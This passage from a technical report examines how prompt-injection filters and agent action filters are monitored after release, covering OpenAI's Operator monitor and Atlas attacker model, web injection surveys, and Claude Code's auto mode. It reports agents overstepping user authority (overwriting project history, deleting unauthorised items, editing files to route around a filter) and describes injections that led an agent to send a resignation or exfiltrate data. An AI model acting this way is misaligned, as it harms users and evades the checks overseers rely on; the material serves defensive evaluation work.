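Anthropic has separately relaxed its limits on which sites the agent can open. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* states that the agent now asks permission before it opens financial sites, which the pilot blocked, while adult and piracy sites remain blocked. The extension is still off by default for organisations that have turned on settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Even after an owner turns it on, the agent can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy.

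## Monitoring and updating after release

A team that relies on complaints and flags to monitor a filter sees its false alarms but hardly any of the attacks it misses. A false alarm interrupts someone who can complain, and it leaves a flag in the log for a reviewer to check. A missed attack leaves only a low score, as harmless items do. If the model ignores the attack, nothing happens, and if it obeys, the user may find out weeks later or never. The team may then keep raising the threshold because nearly every error it sees is a false alarm.

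### The limit of random review

Reading a random sample of the items that the filter let through is unlikely to turn up missed attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose a service screens a million items a day, 100 of them attacks, and its filter has a recall of 90%. The filter misses ten attacks a day, or about one in every 100,000 unflagged items. At a minute per item, reviewers would spend 167 hours reading 10,000 of those items and have a 90% chance of finding no attacks.

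Finding no attacks in a random review would also be weak evidence that the filter works. Even if the filter missed all 100 attacks, only one unflagged item in 10,000 would be an attack, and a review of 10,000 unflagged items would have a 37% chance of finding none. Random review can reveal a large number of identical attacks, but it can't measure recall when attacks are this rare.

### Better places to look

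Reviewers are more likely to find missed attacks among items just below the threshold than in a random sample. Suppose 1,000 items a day fall in that band and two of the ten missed attacks are among them. Reviewers would find both in 17 hours, whereas 1,000 random items would contain 0.01 missed attacks on average. The other eight may have scores near zero, as most of the missed attacks did in Biswas's tests. *DriftNet* (2026) reports the same pattern for a detector that reads an agent's whole run instead of single items. Its errors had scores at the confident extremes, not near the threshold. Reviewing borderline items therefore gives useful examples of missed attacks, but it can't show how many there are in total.

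A second detector of a different kind can provide a rough estimate of the filter's recall. Suppose the filter caught 90 attacks in a day, and the second detector, run over the same traffic, finds 50 attacks that reviewers confirm. If the filter had flagged 45 of those 50, its recall on them is 90%. If that rate holds for all attacks, there were 100 that day and the filter missed ten, of which reviewers have seen only five. Both detectors probably do better on easy attacks, which makes the estimate too high. With the mix of easy and hard attacks in the earlier example of two layers, this method would estimate recall at 92.5% when it was really 90%. It also leaves out any kind of attack that neither detector can recognise.

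The team can also find missed injections by working backwards from harm. If a customer disputes a refund, an engineer can search the agent's log for the text that prompted it. The log must then record what the agent read, with the filter's score and version for each item, which means storing private content for some time. Actions blocked by an action filter are an even better starting point, because the team can trace them before anyone has suffered a loss. For example, a blocked attempt to forward someone's messages may lead to an injection that the input filter passed. Part of this search can be automated. In 98.7% of the attacked runs in its own test, *DriftNet* identified exactly the steps where injections had entered. But tracing needs a visible action to start from, so it won't find an injection that only changed which product an assistant recommended.

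The planted test attacks from the staged rollout can continue after release. With 20 a day and a recall of 95%, the filter should flag about 19. If someone accidentally disconnects the filter, the count drops to zero the same day. A decline in recall from 95% to 90% is much harder to see in the daily count, which falls only from 19 to 18. It is easier to see over a month, when the expected count falls from 570 to 540 out of 600 and chance typically moves it by only five to seven. The label that identifies a planted attack should stay outside the text, so that the detector can't learn to recognise the tests.

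Testing with known attacks won't reveal new techniques, so the team also needs people or programs that keep looking for them. This red teaming shows what could get past the filter, but not how often real attackers use it. Outsiders will look too, whether or not the team invites them. Fortune (2025) reported that social media users were sharing working injections against OpenAI's Atlas browser soon after its launch in October 2025. Rival companies also search for flaws. Brave, which makes a competing browser, had disclosed one in Perplexity's Comet (Fortune, 2025). A team can benefit from this outside testing with little effort of its own if it makes reports easy to submit and has someone ready to reproduce them.

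### Signals to track

Day-to-day monitoring relies on a few numbers that can change for several reasons.

| Signal | A change in the product | A change in the model | A change in the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | A new connector delivers text in an unfamiliar format | A new main model alters the activations that a probe reads | A newsletter or a wave of attacks sets off many flags |
| Appeals by users | A new menu hides the appeal button | The agent gets better at working around blocks, so fewer users complain | New customers bring unfamiliar work |
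| Latency | The agent makes more tool calls per task | A larger detector takes longer | Longer documents need more segments |
| Timeouts | Engineers shorten the time limit | The detector's supplier has an outage | A busy hour overloads the detector |
| Planted-attack recall | A new channel bypasses the filter | A retrained detector runs with the old threshold | Little changes, unless overload causes timeouts |

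Recall on planted attacks can therefore stay at 95% while real attackers move to something the filter has never caught.

Operators need to track the flag rate separately for each channel and language. Suppose 1% of the service's million daily items are in Portuguese, and the FPR on those rises from 0.1% to 1%. Flags on Portuguese items rise from about 10 to 100, but the filter's total flags rise by only 8%, from about 1,090 to 1,180, which a busy day could also cause. Operators should also investigate a sudden fall, since a channel with no flags may have stopped sending its text to the filter.

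To find out why the live flag rate has changed, the team can score a fixed set of harmless items and attacks every day. If those scores move, the filter has changed, perhaps because a supplier replaced the underlying model. If they stay the same while the live flag rate doubles, the cause is more likely the traffic or how the product prepares it.

### From a new attack to a new version

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google updates its defences. Google collects attacks in a central catalogue from human and automated red teams, paid outside researchers and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, classify its technique and impact, and give it an owner. They then generate synthetic variants for training and testing. For immediate threats, Google can change a configuration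 or add a rule that matches a text pattern, which is faster than retraining a model. Retrained detectors, new prompts for judges and further training of Gemini come later. Finally, Google runs simulated attacks against products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. Gavish gives no attack success rates or repair times, so outsiders can't tell how well the cycle works.

For example, suppose the team has deployed the hypothetical detector from the earlier tests, which caught only 4 of 40 fake tool results. A customer reports that the assistant forwarded an invoice, and the team traces this to an email with a fake tool result. On the first day, an engineer writes a rule that matches the email's wording. The team also runs the rule over stored mail that the filter had passed. If it finds 40 more copies, those are also misses, and the team can warn the recipients.

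Next, the team produces 600 variants of six kinds. It uses 300 variants of four kinds to retrain the detector, sets aside another 100 of those kinds for testing, and withholds the other two kinds entirely. It then resets the threshold using recent harmless mail. The table shows how many items each version flags.

| Test set | Current filter | Current filter with the rule | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
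| 100 variants of the kinds used in training | 9 | 35 | 97 |
| 200 variants of the withheld kinds | 18 | 22 | 124 |
| 960 older attacks from other families | 930 | 930 | 912 |
| 10,000 harmless items | 10 | 11 | 10 |

The rule is worth releasing as soon as it passes a quick check on live traffic in shadow mode. It blocks exact copies of the attack and adds one false alarm in 10,000. But it catches only 11% of the withheld variants, because reworded attacks no longer match it. Such rules also tend to flag articles and emails that discuss the attack, so someone should review what this one blocks.

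The retrained detector is much better on the new attacks, but it has one serious defect. It now misses 18 older attacks that the previous version caught, all of them role-play attacks, and its recall on that family has fallen from 97% to 91%. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same trade-off when they improved a detector on one family under a fixed false-alarm budget. The team would have missed the drop without a regression test, which runs every new version on old attacks and harmless items to check that nothing got worse. The sensible next step is to retrain with more role-play examples while the rule blocks the copies. The version that passes then runs in shadow mode and for a small share of users, with both stages shorter than in the first release, and the old version stays ready in case of trouble.

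The retrained detector caught 97% of new variants of the kinds it had trained on, but 62% of variants of the kinds withheld from training. A random split of all 600 variants would probably have hidden this gap. Gavish writes that Google keeps separate training and validation sets, but doesn't say whether variants of the same attack can end up in both. Variants from one language model may also share similar phrasing, so it helps to have a person or a different model write the withheld ones, though the test would still be static.

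It is hard to predict how often a detector will need retraining. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that injection detectors need constant retraining because attack techniques keep changing. Evidence from related fields is mixed. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors for the machine-generated web addresses that malware uses. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of later addresses, and those trained on data up to 2023 deteriorated rapidly within a year or two. By contrast, *PP3D* (2025) reports that a detector for scam web pages still caught 97.8% of attacks collected well after its training data, at an FPR of 1%. A team can measure its own detector's decline by splitting its attack records by date. BrowseSafe++ includes dates that allow such a split.

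### The injection monitor in Operator

OpenAI tested the injection monitor that could pause Operator on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, and reported a recall of 99% and a precision of 90%. The monitor missed one attempt, a borderline example that Operator didn't obey. With only 77 attempts, the true recall on attacks of this kind could still be as low as about 94%.

The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, an FPR of 0.34%. If its errors were independent, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of a needless pause. The 90% precision can't have been calculated from these screens, since 76 correct flags and 46 false ones give 62%. OpenAI doesn't describe the harmless items used to calculate the 90% figure. Precision would be far lower in real use, where attacks are much rarer than in either calculation.

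After one red-teaming session uncovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. But it isn't clear from the system card whether OpenAI measured the 99% on attacks it had held back from the update. If it used the attacks that prompted the update, the result shows that the monitor had learned them, and 79% may be a better estimate of its recall on new attacks found in the next session.

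ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, replaces Operator's single monitor with several monitors and filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI can update them rapidly but gives no recall or FPR for them. The published injection tests cover only the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the new monitors are better than the old one. In scenarios based on red teaming, ChatGPT agent ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions, compared with 82% and 89% for Operator's two models. It resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and send out private data, compared with 75% for Operator's second model. That weaker result makes OpenAI's additional limits, such as restricting the terminal's network access and switching off memory at launch, easier to understand.

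### The automated attacker for Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI described a system that uses a language model to search for prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained this attacker model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Before finalizing an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the agent's full predicted reasoning and actions. The model can revise and retest the draft several times.

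Unlike outside attackers, OpenAI can see the agent's reasoning, and it hopes this will let it find weaknesses first. There is some evidence that it can. OpenAI's own attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports, and could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

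OpenAI issued a security update after this system produced a new class of attacks. It trained a new version of the agent's model against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the model to all Atlas users. It also plans to add techniques from real attacks to the same loop. The account describes a working process, but it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became because it gives no attack success rates from before or after the update. OpenAI's later GPT-Red results don't fill this gap because they are for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had trained against that attacker.

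### Prompt injection on the live web

The base rate of injections was the main unknown in the release decision, and two studies from 2026 help narrow it for web pages. One of them, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. Manual checks confirmed that 12,075 of the 27,860 matches were real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. At that rate, a filter with perfect recall and an FPR of 0.1% would raise about 124 false alarms for each page with an injection.

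Most of these injections would do little harm. The researchers added results from two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. More than half aimed to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Thousands more tried to protect a site's content from reuse or to expose automated visitors. Only 157 contained destructive commands or similar text, and 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions. Those 13 were on ten pages. Even if all ten pages had come from Common Crawl, they would be one page in 120 million.

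A team therefore must decide what counts as an attack before using such a figure. In the earlier cost example, the filter broke even at five attacks per million tasks, but that assumed an average loss of $10,000 per successful attack. Eight nonsense requests per million pages would cause far too little loss to justify the filter. Some wouldn't reach the agent at all, because at least 45% of the injections in Common Crawl were in response headers (technical information sent with a page), which many agents never read.

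The average also doesn't show how unevenly these pages were distributed. All 9,676 were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts. An agent could encounter these injections every day if it reads a job board with many such listings, or never if it doesn't visit those hosts. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they searched text for known phrases. This method would have missed disguised attacks, many attacks in other languages, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents.

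Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and found that most simple matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The real attacks were mostly unsophisticated, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, it would triple in a year. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could have started from a very small base. The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of injections on live pages in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

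For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues began with about 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged in a browser agent's live traffic and roughly 550,000 from the same traffic that matched suspicious patterns. They removed duplicates and had three language models vote on each remaining page. Only 5.3% contained a working instruction to redirect an agent. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those pages, about nine in ten of its flags were false alarms by this standard. The total number of pages the agent read is not public, so these records don't give a base rate for such pages.

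Injections on the web are also weak now, but they may get stronger. Chen and colleagues tested injections from their benchmark, most of which came from live pages, against seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise them over as many as 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and 95.41% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. The originals therefore rarely succeeded largely because their writers put little effort into them.

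The archive searches leave out private email and most social media, where an attacker can choose a victim. A team whose agent reads such material has to estimate the base rate from its own traffic. It can estimate the total number of attacks by dividing the number of confirmed attacks by the filter's recall. Ninety confirmed attacks in a million items mean about 100 in total if recall is 90%, but 180 if it is 50%.

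## A documented case: auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that combines an input probe with an action filter and lets the agent work without asking a person to approve each step. Anthropic released it as an option in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. It published test results both times, so outsiders can compare its decisions with much of the evidence behind them.

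### The two layers

The probe scans what the agent's tools return and adds a warning to suspicious text. The action filter is a prompted language model that judges proposed actions. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results.

Many actions never reach the action filter. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files in the project folder because developers can review those edits later in version control, the software that records changes to a project. The filter checks shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and most other actions.

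Anthropic also tested the filter with more and less input. The filter did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when its input included tool results and the agent's own commentary. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it oversteps while trying to help, it misjudges what an action will affect, a prompt injection redirects it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the filter mainly for the first two because it had real examples of them. The filter can also stop injections, because the action an attacker wants rarely matches what the user asked for. An attacker can still succeed by steering the agent towards an action that looks like part of the task, so Anthropic added the probe. Anthropic plausibly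 argues that getting past both layers is much harder than getting past either one, but its March account gives no rate for attacks that get past both.

The filter uses the user's messages to determine what the user permits, so it is vulnerable to hostile text in them. *Ajar* (2026), an outside comparison of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call the testers requested in the user's message. Allowing them is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but people also paste in emails and error reports that someone else wrote.

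### The March figures

The filter works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. In the table, "overeager" means the agent overstepped while trying to help, and "exfiltration" means sending private data out.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
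| FPR on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release actions but cannot block additional ones. It released about 95% of the harmless flagged actions, along with 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the exfiltration attempts. That looks like a good trade for an agent that works unattended, because the first stage alone would block one harmless action in twelve.

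The 17% is imprecise because it corresponds to about nine actions out of 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. It may also be too low. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The 10,000 tool calls came from Anthropic's staff, so the FPR could differ for customers.

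In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had tried rewording the filter's prompt, but found no fix that did more good than harm. *Intent Contracts* (2026) described the same difficulty in November, noting that a filter has to infer what the user authorised from the command and the user's words.

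All of these figures are for the action filter. Anthropic gave no error rate for the probe, and none of the three test sets consists of injection attacks. The filter's 83% recall on overeager actions therefore doesn't measure its recall on injections.

Given the 17%, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip all permission checks and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. It meant the feature for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

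### A test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues ran an independent test in April (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) using requests that leave room for an agent to overreach. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the request was, how many items it might cover and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel the user's own stale job when the same queue contains a similarly named job that the agent must not touch.

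The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another model judged whether each action was authorised, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 of these judgments.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Of these, allowed | Authorised | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the filter | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip the filter | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
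| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

More than a third of the actions skipped the filter because they were edits to files in the project folder. The simulated systems kept their records in that folder, so when the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the records directly. This gap is serious for projects whose files control live systems, but in many other projects, editing a local file would delete nothing outside that file.

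The filter also made many mistakes on the actions it did judge, including both wrong approvals and wrong blocks. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) points out that holding back may be defensible when a request is this vague, so some of the 22 blocked actions may reflect sensible caution. Higher stakes made the filter stricter but not much more accurate. Over all actions, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75% in the high-stakes settings, while the false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%.

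The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. The difference is four tasks out of 128, with one run of each, so it could easily be due to chance.

As Ji and colleagues stress, the 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed forbidden items next to permitted ones, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions arose in ordinary work. The 81% also includes actions that the filter never received, so the 70% is the closer comparison, though it still comes from much harder cases. A team whose users give vague instructions about shared systems should take the result seriously. The test did not cover injection, because every user was honest and the researchers planted no hostile text.

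### The evidence for a new default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on some of its plans. People who wanted to avoid permission prompts could already turn it on, so the change would mainly affect people who had never chosen a setting and had been approving actions by hand. Anthropic therefore needed a different comparison from the one in March, and set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

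Average users don't set a high standard for approving actions. They approved 97% of permission prompts. They do read some of what they are shown, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode does not apply the broadest rules.

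In the study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, so having them check whatever auto mode allowed would have cut the misses only to 110.

The testers were working in an environment built for the study and not on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. The research vendor also replaced an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which is probably easier for a filter to catch than one that grows out of the user's own request, as the commands missed in March did. These objections are unlikely to reverse the result for inattentive users, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large, but they make 89% a poor estimate of recall in real work.

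The second comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total number of sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,600 auto mode sessions. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different work or habits.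 The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's case, but it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the filter, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then compared the old and new versions of the filter on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

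The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% over both sets of attacks, one of which Anthropic had used for the repair. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the reported changes would leave it at about 7.8%, so most of the improvement would have carried over. This is good evidence that the repair worked on more than the examples Anthropic had received. But both versions had to be tested on the same unseen attacks, so the retest was a static test of the new filter. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the stronger filter blocks more harmless actions.

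The last study was the only one about prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts on any of the three models succeeded.

However, the models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the filter had almost nothing to stop. With all permission checks off and no added safeguards, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and auto mode could have stopped at most those two.

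Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models it reported on. Nobody adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode. Repeats of one scenario are not independent, so the rule of three applies to the 72 scenarios rather than to every attempt. By that rule, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of such scenarios.

The same scenarios were a better test of OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, which also checks actions automatically, because more attacks succeeded without it. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which might do better.

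The browser test in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is much better evidence about auto mode, because many of its attacks succeeded when the safeguards were off. Both that test and the Trajectory Labs test compared auto mode with an unguarded agent, so neither measured how often a person approving each action would have stopped an injection.

The August evidence is weakest on false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block, and takes this as a sign that the filter is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at the FPR of 0.4% from March, a session in which the filter judges 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent. Depending on how long Gusto's sessions are, false alarms could account for all of those blocks.

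### A dispute over a successful attack

*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in late August on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack worked in three or four of five runs, depending on the set-up. Rehberger cautioned that samples this small don't give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

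Willison (2026) first presented the attack as a challenge to Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Three days later he added an objection from a commenter on Lobste.rs, who pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from a website. Willison agreed and reclassified the attack as one that works through the agent's environment.

This was not an injection by Kale and Vishwanath's definition either, so the demonstration doesn't contradict the result from Trajectory Labs. The distinction matters for scoring an injection detector, but not to a user whose computer runs a malicious program. Anthropic had designed the action filter to block dangerous actions whatever caused them, and by that standard the filter failed. Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping passwords and keys out of it. Anthropic also recommended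 isolated environments when it launched auto mode in March.

### From option to default

Anthropic's staff used auto mode heavily before it became the default. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic gives new Claude Code features to its employees first and ships only those they keep using. Staff he interviewed said that almost everyone at the company used auto mode by July.

The public rollout of auto mode began in the week of 23 March 2026, according to a copy of the release notes on jc-aiwiki. Auto mode was at first a research preview for Team plan customers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve its use. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced it for the cheaper Pro plan. Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records that from 11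 July, customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft could use it without first changing a setting.

Auto mode became the default on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. Enterprise customers and those who pay through the API still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

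Anthropic's documentation and the independent *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) both state that by November auto mode was also the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions of Claude Code on every plan. However, organisations with the settings for US health privacy law start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, as do scripted runs with no person present. Anthropic can quickly roll back auto mode by switching it off remotely.

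The filter ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, though customers can select a different model. It also receives more context, including the project's standing instructions and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The rules on consent are stricter. To clear a block, a user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. The stricter rules address the main cause of the March misses, but Anthropic has published no new miss rate for overeager actions. Most edits in the project folder still skip the filter, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found remains.

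In March, Claude Code ended a scripted run after repeated blocks. It now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also gives a hijacked agent more chances to find an action that the filter allows.

### Whether the evidence justified each step

The March launch needed the least evidence because auto mode was optional and Anthropic offered it mainly to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. Even if the filter missed 30% of overeager actions, the upper end of the interval, those users would be much safer than before.

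The evidence for the August default was good enough to show that an inattentive user is a poor safeguard against an agent that oversteps, and that auto mode is very probably a better one. Users who would refuse more than 89% of commands like those in the tester study would do better to keep manual approval. They can switch back with a keystroke if they know the default has changed, and Anthropic shows a notice the first time the new default applies. The change does less for the users at greatest risk, who had set Claude Code to skip all checks. They might receive a prompt to switch, but they kept their setting unless they accepted.

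Anthropic staff claimed more about injection than the published results support. Before the announcement, Cat Wu told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Afterward, her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that Anthropic should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta", using Willison's name for the three conditions that make data theft possible. In one test, the unguarded models already resisted 99.91% of attacks, so that test can't support these claims. The browser test supports only the narrower claim that auto mode stopped many attacks that would otherwise have worked. To support the broader claim, Anthropic would need an error rate for the probe and results against attackers who can see what the filter blocks and keep adapting. Anthropic is more cautious in its documentation, where it warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

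The October extension has the weakest published evidence. Anthropic wrote that it had tested auto mode internally and with outside red-teamers before making it the default in Claude Code, and had used the findings to strengthen it across its products. But all the figures it published are for Claude Code. Many people use the other apps for work that has little to do with programming, and may have no version control to undo a mistake. The FPR from Anthropic's programmers and the miss rates on coding tasks may not hold in those apps.
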